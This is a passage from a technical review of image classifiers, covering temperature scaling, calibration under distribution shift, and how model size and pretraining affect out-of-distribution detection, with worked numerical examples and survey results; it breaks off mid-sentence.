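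Pretraining could reconcile the two findings. Many of the networks in Minderer and colleagues' survey were trained on up to 300 million images before ImageNet, and in the BiT family the larger networks gained the most accuracy from additional data. If a large network needs that much data to stay accurate on damaged images, size would improve calibration under shift only with heavy pretraining. Testing this conjecture would require training several sizes of one architecture, each with and without pretraining, and comparing all of them on the same shifted images. Until then, the reversal is a finding about the pretrained families in which Minderer and colleagues saw it, and a poor guide to networks trained from scratch on a small dataset.

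### Medical images

Medical collections are usually small, with few classes that often differ only in subtle details. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet or larger collections, to four medical tasks: finding cancer in breast ultrasound images, pneumonia in chest X-rays, seven types of skin lesion in close-up photographs, and retinal disease in optical scans of the eye. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt was far worse calibrated than ViT.

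The unusual response to shift also disappeared. When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to the skin images, ECE rose with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the behaviour seen on ImageNet came from training, mainly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the architectures. The evidence is weaker for the breast task, because that collection has only 780 images in total, too few for a precise ECE.

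An earlier study, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021), adapted BiT networks with 24 million to 380 million parameters to mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The largest network with the most pretraining data gave the best results on all three tasks. On the skin photographs, its accuracy was 5.3 percentage points above that of a standard ResNet-50. Mustafa and colleagues report that these improvements did not worsen calibration. On ImageNet, by contrast, larger BiT networks were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE.

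## Temperature scaling: what it corrects and where it fails

Much of a network's miscalibration comes from confidences that are too high or too low on average. Temperature scaling corrects this error with a single number, the temperature $T$, without changing the network. Guo and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2017, and it is still the most common correction. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

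### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out labelled images that played no part in training. Minderer and colleagues used 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, and Hekler and colleagues used 5,000.
2. Freeze the network's weights and record its logits for these images.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on them.
4. For every new image, divide all logits by that $T$ before applying the softmax.

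In symbols, with $n$ held-out images:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,\,y_i}(T)\right)$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and so lowers the confidence. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting $T=2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. An overconfident network therefore usually gets a $T$ above 1. A $T$ below 1 has the opposite effect and is usual for underconfident networks.

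Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest, and the predicted class and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that is linear in the logits guarantees this.

They also show that $T$ is easy to find, because the NLL is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If the network makes no mistakes, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the rescaled network ends up with a confidence of 1 on nearly every image. This can happen when the held-out set is too small. For example, a network with 95% accuracy has about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 30 images. One remedy that Mattei and Loureiro mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that would leave an underconfident network uncorrected. Another is to add a small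 penalty that keeps $T$ away from extreme values.

Temperature scaling minimises the NLL a second time, on held-out images. This helps because it fits only one parameter, which can overfit far less than the network's millions of weights.

### How one number can change the order of images

Temperature scaling keeps the order of classes within each image, but it can change the order of images by confidence. Take two images with three possible classes:

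| | Logits | Confidence at $T=0.5$ | at $T=1$ | at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4, 3, −10 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Image B | 4, 2.2, 2.2 | 0.948 | 0.752 | 0.552 |

At $T=1$ the network is more confident about image B, but at $T=2$ it is more confident about image A, with the order changing at a temperature of about 1.15. Image A has one close rival to the top class, and the third class is practically ruled out. Image B's top class has a wider lead, but over two rivals. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on the strongest rival, so it is higher for B. Raising the temperature gives weaker rivals more weight, so B's two rivals together lower its confidence more than A's single rival lowers A's. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of weak rivals can add up to the same effect. With two classes the order can never change, because confidence depends only on the difference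 between the two logits.

Such swaps affect the AUROC when one of the two predictions is right and the other is wrong. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most of their 523 ImageNet classifiers, often considerably, and also improved their selective classification. The networks that gained AUROC tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose it.

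The example suggests why. A fitted temperature below 1 moves a network left in the table, where confidence depends more on the lead over the strongest rival. If the raw logits were half as large as those shown, the raw confidences would be those in the last column, and fitting $T=0.5$ would put B above A. This improves the ranking if a close second class is a better sign of a mistake than many weak rivals. The explanation fits both the gains below 1 and the losses above 1, but it is inferred from the arithmetic, and the correct predictions could in principle be the ones with close rivals.

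Temperature scaling fits $T$ by minimising the NLL, so any improvement in ranking is a by-product. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, instead chose $T$ to minimise the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which depends directly on ranking. A user who needs only a threshold for abstaining can do the same, but the resulting confidences may no longer match accuracy.

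### Why scaling can raise the calibration error

Galil and colleagues also found networks whose ECE rose after temperature scaling. They attribute this to fitting the temperature by minimising NLL, since the temperature that gives the lowest NLL may not give the lowest ECE.

Temperature scaling can lower the NLL while raising the ECE, as an example with two classes shows. Suppose the network gives 90% of images a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 80% of them, so these predictions are perfectly calibrated. It gives the other 10% a confidence of 0.999 but is right on only 95%. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.049, or about 0.005. Mistakes made at a confidence of 0.999 add heavily to the NLL, so the fit raises the temperature to 1.13. This lowers the overconfident predictions only from 0.999 to 0.998, but it lowers the well-calibrated ones from 0.80 to 0.77. The NLL falls from 0.485 to 0.483, while the ECE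 rises to 0.029.

In the two-class case, the gaps between accuracy and confidence, each weighted by the difference between the two logits, sum to zero at the fitted temperature. Images with extreme logits therefore strongly affect the fit. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, who choose the $T$ at which mean confidence equals accuracy. In the example, this gives a temperature of about 1.02 and an ECE of 0.010, which is better than the NLL fit but still worse than no scaling. A single temperature cannot lower one group's confidence without also changing the other's.

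### Comparing networks after scaling

Scaling often changes which network looks better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues compared the ECE of ConvNeXt and ViT on ImageNet before and after it:

| | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt's ECE was more than twice ViT's before temperature scaling but slightly lower than ViT's afterward. Most of ConvNeXt's error was the same underconfidence on nearly all images, which a single temperature can correct. Scaling barely changed the Swin transformer's ECE, so its errors must have had a different form, perhaps overconfidence in some ranges and underconfidence in others, as in the two-group example.

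Temperature scaling also affects comparisons between model sizes. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE rose slightly with size within most families, but only after scaling. The MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT families overlapped when raw confidences were used and separated once each network had its own fitted temperature. The results for BiT, a ResNet design, also became consistent with those Guo and colleagues had reported for ImageNet ResNets. Minderer and colleagues treat average over- or underconfidence as a confounder because it can depend on incidental choices such as training length.

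Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing and tested it on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, smoothed networks had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how severely the images were corrupted. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The researchers therefore advise training without label smoothing and adjusting the temperature afterwards, at least where calibration is the goal.

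Galil and colleagues saw less change in the rankings. The order of the families in their survey stayed similar after temperature scaling, although the worst families closed most of their gap to the middle. The best ViTs remained ahead on both AUROC and ECE. Temperature scaling therefore leaves some differences between architectures or training recipes. But it removes a large component of raw ECE that has little to do with size, so the scaled figures are a better basis for comparing small and large networks.

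### Why the correction fails under distribution shift

The fitted temperature closes the gap between confidence and accuracy on the held-out images. If the gap is different on new images, the correction will be too large or too small, and may even move confidence in the wrong direction.

Consider an underconfident network with an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on familiar images. Temperature scaling raises the mean confidence to 0.86. Suppose, for simplicity, that a shift lowers the confidence by the same amount with and without scaling:

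| | Accuracy | Mean confidence, unscaled | Mean confidence, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mild shift | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Severe shift | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Under the mild shift, scaling still reduces the gap, from 0.06 to 0.03. Under the severe shift, the unscaled network is almost calibrated because it was initially underconfident. Scaling removes that underconfidence and leaves the network overconfident by 0.10.

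Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern when they fitted the correction on ordinary ImageNet images and applied it to shifted ones. For ConvNeXt, scaling greatly reduced the ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is modest, but raised it on the much harder ImageNet-A. For EVA, another underconfident network, scaling raised the ECE even on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-C, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, averaged over 19 kinds of corruption. More flexible corrections also left EVA worse calibrated at these severities than no correction did, so the problem is the images used for fitting, not the simplicity of temperature scaling.

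Temperature scaling gives an overconfident network a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. This is the right direction under distribution shift, which usually requires even lower confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A. Newer networks still had a lower ECE than older ones after scaling, even under severe shift. Even if scaling worsens a newer network's calibration, that is not in itself a reason to choose an older one.

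Minderer and colleagues measured the mismatch by finding the best temperature for each data set. For most networks, the best temperature was slightly above 1 on ordinary ImageNet images and rose as the corruption in ImageNet-C became more severe. For the underconfident EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, it started below 1. No single temperature can suit all these conditions, and choosing a new one requires labelled images from the new source. Fitting it to those images takes little computation, but users often do not know that the source has changed.

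### More flexible corrections

Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with an increasing function that maps raw probabilities to corrected ones. It can lower confidence in one range and raise it in another, which a temperature cannot do. Spline calibration has the same aim but uses smooth curves joined at fixed points. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, both methods beat temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet images for all six architectures. Their advantage shrank as shift grew, and temperature scaling beat both for ViT at the highest severity.

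Hekler and colleagues also tried ensemble temperature scaling, which needs only one network despite its name. It mixes the scaled probabilities with the raw ones and with a uniform distribution over the classes. For the newer networks, it improved very little on ordinary temperature scaling.

The methods ranked differently on medical images, where temperature scaling and its ensemble variant were the most reliable across the four tasks, ahead of isotonic regression and splines. All the corrections worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet but helped less with breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The breast dataset may have been too small to fit a flexible curve, but that is a less likely explanation for the retinal dataset, which has more than 109,000 images.

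Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class, which requires 1,001,000 parameters for 1,000 classes. It can change the predicted class and so reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that it performed worse than temperature scaling, but later versions that penalise large parameters are competitive, according to Mattei and Loureiro's review.

As the earlier VGG16 result showed, binning can hide much of the calibration error that remains after recalibration. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed scaling-binning, which first fits a smooth correction, then sorts the corrected confidences into bins and outputs the average of each bin. Because the network can then output only a limited number of values, one can measure its calibration error properly. The older histogram binning method has the same advantage, but it outputs the share of correct labels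 in each bin, which is noisier. With 100 bins on ImageNet, the calibration error of scaling-binning was one fifth that of histogram binning. However, scaling-binning gives all images in a bin the same confidence, so they can no longer be ranked against each other.

Another approach gives each image its own temperature. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) and related work, a second model computes the temperature from the image or from the first network's response to it. The predicted class still cannot change, but the ranking of images by confidence can change much more than with a shared temperature. The drawback is that the second model must also be fitted and can overfit.

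Cattelan and Silva use a simpler form of the same idea. They subtract the mean from an image's logits and divide by the length of the resulting vector, so that the image's own logits determine its temperature. The largest normalised logit then serves as the confidence score:

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar{z}}{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \bar{z} \rVert_p}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the mean logit. The exponent $p$ sets how the length is measured and is the only parameter to tune. With $p=2$, image A from the earlier example scores 0.45 and image B scores 0.82. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes neither score, so a shared temperature does not affect this ranking.

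Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, such corrections reduced a normalised version of the AURC by up to 62%, using no more than one labelled image per class. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which no threshold could bring above 95% accuracy before the correction, reached 98% afterwards while answering 55.3% of images. ViT-L/16-384, one of the best networks at ranking in Galil and colleagues' survey, reached 98% at 61.9% coverage. The logits of EfficientNet-V2-XL must therefore have contained the information needed to spot many of its errors, although the softmax confidence obscured it.

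Cattelan and Silva report that, after correction, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective classification performance. The methods that helped on familiar images also helped under distribution shift. If the link with accuracy holds within families, larger networks should usually be better at selective classification because they are more accurate, even in families such as XCiT where their raw confidences rank predictions less well. The corrected score can set a threshold for abstaining, but it is not a probability, so a user who needs calibrated confidences has to convert it first.

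### Does a larger network need a different temperature?

The evidence supports fitting a separate temperature for each network, but not the stronger claim that larger networks need higher temperatures. That claim would follow if extra capacity always led to more overconfidence, as Guo and colleagues' account of ResNets suggests. The right temperature depends on the scale of the logits, which can vary without any change in what the network has learned. If one network's logits are exactly twice another's, the first needs twice the temperature, and after scaling the two give identical probabilities.

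Recent work on ImageNet supports this. *STAMP* (2026), a method for predicting how well networks will cope with shifted data, fits a separate temperature for each network on 2,000 held-out images because the scale of the logits differs between architectures. The scale differs most in networks pretrained without labels, whose training does not control the size of the logits. The networks with working classifiers had temperatures of at most 1.37. The rest had broken final layers, with accuracies of at most 0.2% and temperatures of at least 5.76. An extreme temperature is therefore more likely to mean that a network is faulty than that it is large.

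The temperatures in Minderer and colleagues' study also varied with the training recipe and the test images, and they give no rule linking temperature to model size. There is no simple theoretical rule either. Mattei and Loureiro point to results on logistic regression, a much simpler model, in which calibration changes in one direction and then reverses as the number of parameters grows.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested whether model size matters when people disagree about the label. He trained ResNets with 11, 25 and 44 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and used a version of the test set labelled by about 51 people per image. For each network he fitted one temperature to the usual single labels and another to the distribution of human answers. The temperature fitted to the human answers was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted to single labels, so fitting to single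 labels left all three networks more confident than the human answers warranted.

Using the temperature fitted to single labels, rather than the one fitted to human answers, raised the Brier score against the human answers by 0.002 for the smallest network and 0.003 for the largest. Dogah attributes this difference to size, but 0.001 among three small networks is weak evidence. The two fits also minimised different losses, NLL for the single labels and the Brier score for the human answers, so part of the difference in temperature may come from the loss. All three networks needed a similar adjustment, which suggests that the type of label matters more than the number of parameters, at least at this scale.

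Someone who replaces a small network with a larger one should fit a new temperature instead of reusing the old one. This requires one pass over a few thousand labelled images and a search for a single number, which takes negligible computation compared with training. The images should come from the same source as those the network will classify in use, because the best temperature can change with the source even when the network stays the same.

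## Model size and the detection of unfamiliar classes

Temperature scaling can match confidence to accuracy only for classes the network was trained to recognize. A user who expects images of anything else also needs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which gives each image a score and rejects those below a threshold. Larger networks are usually better at this, but some of their advantage may come from pretraining data that contain the supposedly unknown classes. Even with very large networks, many unfamiliar images score above the threshold.

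### Turning a classifier into a detector

A score can use a trained classifier's logits $z_k$, its features $h(x)$, or both. The features are the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for image $x$, which the last layer turns into logits. In the five common scores below, a higher value means a more familiar image.

| Score | Formula | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | logits |
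| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | logits |
| Energy | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$ | features |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $-\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}\rVert$ | features |

MSP is the ordinary confidence. It ignores the overall level of the logits, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same confidence, 0.67, as logits of 2, 1 and 0, but the maximum logits are 12 and 2, and the energy scores are 12.4 and 2.4. If unfamiliar images produce low logits for every class, the maximum logit and the energy score can detect this, while MSP cannot.

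The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around those means. In the distance to the closest mean, a deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a step of two units in the first direction gives a squared distance of 1, while a step of one unit in the second gives 4.

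The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a test image's feature vector to $h_{(k)}$, the $k$-th closest feature vector among the training images, usually after scaling all vectors to length 1. It requires no assumption about the shape of each class, but the system must store the training features.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared these scores and many others on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They split the unknown images into a hard group, "near-OOD", and an easier one, "far-OOD". The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far group contains species photographs, textures and a varied selection from the Open Images collection. ImageNet's classes are so diverse that the researchers grouped the test sets by how hard detectors found them, not by what they show. The AUROCs, in per cent,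 were:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1 | 90.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the five on the far group and the second worst on the near group. Temperature scaling, which can change how images rank by confidence, raised the AUROC of MSP to 77.1 and 87.6. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark.

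Training also affects detection at a fixed model size. Training the same ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 76.0 to 77.5. ASH, the best scoring method in the comparison, gained more, rising from 78.2 to 82.2. A comparison between network sizes therefore has to hold both the scoring method and the training recipe fixed.

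### Difficulty levels tailored to each network

The choice of unknown images can favour some networks over others. ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, contains unknown classes that were selected because a ResNet-50 failed to detect them. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O, largely because of how the set's classes were selected.

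Their alternative builds a separate test for each combination of network and scoring rule:

1. Start with the roughly 20,000 classes of ImageNet-21K and remove everything that overlaps with the 1,000 known classes. "Bear" has to go because "brown bear" is a known class, and "pool table" because its photographs usually contain pool balls, another known class.
2. Run the network on 150 images from each remaining class and average its confidence. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
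3. Sort the classes by this average and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, so that each position of the window gives a group of similar difficulty.
4. Pick the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10. For each level, compute the AUROC between the ImageNet validation images and 50 fresh images from every class in the group.

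Level 5 thus contains the classes of median difficulty for that network. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one network, so difficulty depends heavily on the network. One exception is the viceroy, a butterfly that differs from the monarch, a known class, by one black line across the hindwing. All the networks labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

The drawback is that two networks at the same level are usually tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that a comparison at level 10 is still valid. If network A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than network B has on B's hardest, A would also have a higher AUROC than B on B's hardest classes, because A should do at least as well on those as on its own hardest.

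The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose all known images have a confidence of 0.9. An unknown class with a confidence of 0.6 on every image is then perfectly detectable. An unknown class with 0.99 on half its images and 0.1 on the other half has a lower average, 0.545, but an AUROC of only 0.5. No such argument exists for the middle levels, where a result shows how well a network detects classes that are moderately hard for it.

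### Accuracy and size across the 525 networks

Accuracy on the known classes was the best single predictor of detection performance. Its Spearman correlation with the AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.73 at severity levels 0 to 8. Vaze and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that classifiers that do well on known classes also tend to be good at recognising unknown ones.

The idea is older still. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-18 on half of ImageNet's classes and another on half of the classes in Places-434, a collection of scene photographs, and treated the remaining classes in each collection as unknown. The ImageNet network had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.785 with MSP, compared with 55% and 0.589 for the Places network. The two collections differ in more than difficulty, so this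 comparison alone is weak evidence that detection depends on accuracy. In a separate experiment on depth and width, detection followed accuracy, and two networks of different depth but similar accuracy detected unknown classes about equally well. This suggests that larger models detect unknown classes better because they are more accurate.

A simple calculation shows why the two should be related. Networks tend to be less confident about known images that they misclassify, and these images are easily confused with unknown ones. Suppose that a correctly classified image scores higher than a random unknown image 90% of the time, and a misclassified one only 50% of the time. With accuracy $a$,

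$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.9\,a + 0.5\,(1-a)$$

Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% then increases the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.86, even if the network has learned nothing new about unknown classes. Going from 85% to 90% adds only 0.02, so accuracy should predict detection less well among the best networks. Galil and colleagues observed this among the most accurate 20% of networks, where the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. In this group, a network's ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones predicted detection better, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

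Across all networks, parameter count had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with the AUROC at level 5. A positive correlation again means that larger networks did better. The correlation was often much stronger within families, such as the transformer family Swin (0.94) and EfficientNetV2 (0.89), but it was strongly negative in a few, including Twins (−0.94) and Res2Net (−0.85). Three families also appear in the earlier table on calibration and ranking, which came from the same team's companion survey, though the two surveys may not group the networks the same way.

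| Family | Size and calibration | Size and ranking | Size and OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.47 |

In all three families, model size had a stronger positive correlation with OOD detection than with calibration or ranking. Larger ViTs were usually worse calibrated but better at detecting unknown classes. The correlation was positive even in EfficientNet, whose gains from scaling are unreliable. These correlations have the same limits as the earlier ones, and larger networks in a family may also have been pretrained on more data.

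### Training recipes, CLIP and the choice of score

Some ViTs were the best detectors both overall and for their size. ViT-L/32-384, a large version that takes images 384 pixels wide, came first at every severity level. ViTs trained with other recipes did not stand out, even with similar amounts of data. The successful ViTs also performed best in the companion survey on calibration and ranking, and their advantage remains unexplained.

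Galil and colleagues again compared training methods in matched pairs of networks. Distillation gave the largest improvement at most levels above 3, but pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more at level 3 and below.

CLIP can also detect unknown classes in zero-shot use. Its score is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the image's vector and that of the best-matching class name. The best CLIP network had a higher AUROC, averaged over all levels, than 96% of the other networks. Its lead shrank as the classes became harder, and at level 10 the network fell below the median.

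Galil and colleagues suspect that the class names are the cause. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so an unknown butterfly may match the text "monarch butterfly" even if it looks different. CLIP also illustrates that detecting unknown classes and ranking predictions on known classes are separate skills. With cosine similarity, it detected unknown classes well but was poor at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Adding a softmax or a final layer trained on ImageNet improved the ranking considerably but made the detection of unknown classes mediocre.

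The effect of the scoring rule also depended on the network. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit worsened detection for most of the 525 networks but greatly improved it for ViTs, raising the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%. Testing networks with MSP alone may therefore underestimate how well large transformers detect unfamiliar classes.

### Pretraining on the unknown classes

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan made an influential case for large pretrained transformers. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance to the labelled classes and argued that fine-tuning all of a large ViT's weights on the known classes was important for detecting similar unknown ones. OpenOOD v1.5 added tests of CLIP and of DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained on images without labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free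 Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil cite OpenOOD v1.5 as part of the evidence that DINOv2's features work well even with simple scores such as nearest neighbours.

The unknown classes behind such results may not have been truly unknown to the networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 54 networks from nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 known ones. Up to about 75% accuracy, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above that, networks of similar accuracy differed more in AUROC, and pretraining data made a larger difference. The best ViT and ConvNeXt networks had a much higher AUROC than others of nearly the same accuracy, but they had first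 trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the test classes.

This overlap affects both SSB-hard and all eleven severity levels in the 525-network study, because they take their classes from ImageNet-21K. Part of the benefit that Galil and colleagues found for ImageNet-21K pretraining therefore comes from having seen the test classes, though how much is unknown. This prior exposure probably does not explain all of the ViTs' lead, because one of the successful recipes uses no pretraining.

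Zhang and colleagues treat a similar overlap as an error in training with outliers, which shows the network examples of unknown images. They write that the first version of OpenOOD let the outlier classes overlap with the test classes, which made detection a trivial supervised task. They removed the overlap in version 1.5. Such overlap is hard to remove for a network pretrained on a vast web collection, which is likely to include pictures of most everyday objects.

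Whether the overlap matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a company wants to reject photographs of common objects, it benefits from a network that has seen those objects in pretraining, and the high AUROC is a fair forecast of how well the network will detect them. If the unknown images will show a new product or a rare disease, the same AUROC probably overstates how well the network will do. Estimating the effect of size alone would require comparing small and large networks pretrained on the same data and tested on classes missing from that data.

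### Known classes among the "unknown" images

Test sets can also contain the opposite error, images of known classes labeled "unknown". Bitterwolf and colleagues documented this contamination in older ImageNet test sets in 2023 and selected the images of NINCO by hand to avoid it. The problem is common when researchers use one dataset as the unknowns for another. Roady and colleagues removed 18 classes that ImageNet and Places-434 share. For tests on the small CIFAR images, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from a shrunken ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that showed known classes.

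A good detector gives such an image a high score and loses points for it. Let $q$ be the share of contaminated images in the test set, and let $A$ be the detector's AUROC on the truly unknown ones. If the contaminated images look like ordinary known images, the detector ranks them above or below other known images with equal probability, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q$$

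With 20% contamination, a perfect detector reaches an AUROC of 0.90. A large network with a true AUROC of 0.95 and a small one with 0.85 would score 0.86 and 0.78, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.08. Contaminated test sets make scale look less useful than it is, whereas unknown classes in the pretraining data make it look more useful. Both errors can affect a reported difference between a small and a large network.

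### Why unfamiliar images can look familiar

Li and colleagues argue that cleaner tests and larger networks will not solve the underlying problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell the known classes apart. They trained a ResNet-18 that reached 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two classes overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

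Another weakness of scores based on logits is that they measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, rather than whether it belongs to any of them. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from different known classes, so uncertainty about their labels is justified. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Conversely, networks often assigned very high confidence to images of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class.

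Distribution shift causes similar false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the known-class images, so that a good detector had to accept them. All current methods had great difficulty with this task. A user who sees many rejected images therefore cannot conclude that they show new classes.

To see how many unknown images get through, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that each detector accepts 95% of known images, then counted the unknown images that it also accepts. With MSP, the shares for some of their networks were:

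| Network | ImageNet-OOD accepted | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 81% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 70% | 53% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 48% |

The three ResNets improve slowly but steadily with size. The large ConvNeXt V2 is not clearly better than the base version. The giant DINOv2 network is the best of the six, yet it still accepts more than half of the ImageNet-OOD images. It was also pretrained differently from the others, so its lead can't be attributed to size alone.

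### Estimating the error that no score can remove

Poor detection can have two causes. The features may lack the information that distinguishes known from unknown images, or the score may fail to use it. Li and colleagues separated the two with what they call an oracle. They took the features of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, using the correct answers. They then measured its AUROC on images held out from this training:

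$$\text{irreducible error} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}}$$

The oracle has a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which never sees labelled unknown images. If even the oracle confuses some images, their features are probably indistinguishable. Across the twelve networks analysed, from ResNet-18 upwards, the oracle's error fell very slowly with scale and was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14.

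"Irreducible" is a strong word for this estimate, because a different network or an earlier layer may contain information missing from the one network's final features used here. The oracle is also linear, so it can separate the two sets only with a flat boundary. A curved boundary, which Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can both produce, might do better. The oracle is best read as an approximate ceiling, and Li and colleagues introduce it as a stand-in for the best possible performance.

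Real detectors fell well short of this ceiling. For each network, the researchers took the best of six scores, including MSP, maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance, and its AUROC was always below the oracle's. Much of the gap came from features that vary between images but are unrelated to whether the class is known. To show this, the researchers reduced the features to their main directions of variation and kept however many gave the best result, again using labelled unknown images. Across four networks, this raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average.

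The useful directions differed between sets of unknown images. For a small ViT, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and unfamiliar species worse. A developer who does not know what kind of unknown images the model will encounter therefore cannot choose the directions in advance. Larger networks had better features but still had much of this second kind of error. Constraints during training, such as spectral normalisation, are meant to make distances between features more meaningful.

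### Frozen features and the choice of detector

The most recent evidence is more favourable to scale. In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues asked whether a pretrained network's features are good enough for OOD detection without class labels or further training. They tested 59 combinations of network and task, 51 with images and 8 with text. Their main size comparison used the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

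Their first detector is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. Since it has no labels, it uses a single mean and covariance for all training images instead of a mean for each class. The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the features more locally. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the feature vectors $z$ of known images. This model estimates the score $s(z)$, the direction in which feature vectors become more common and how steeply. The detector then computes

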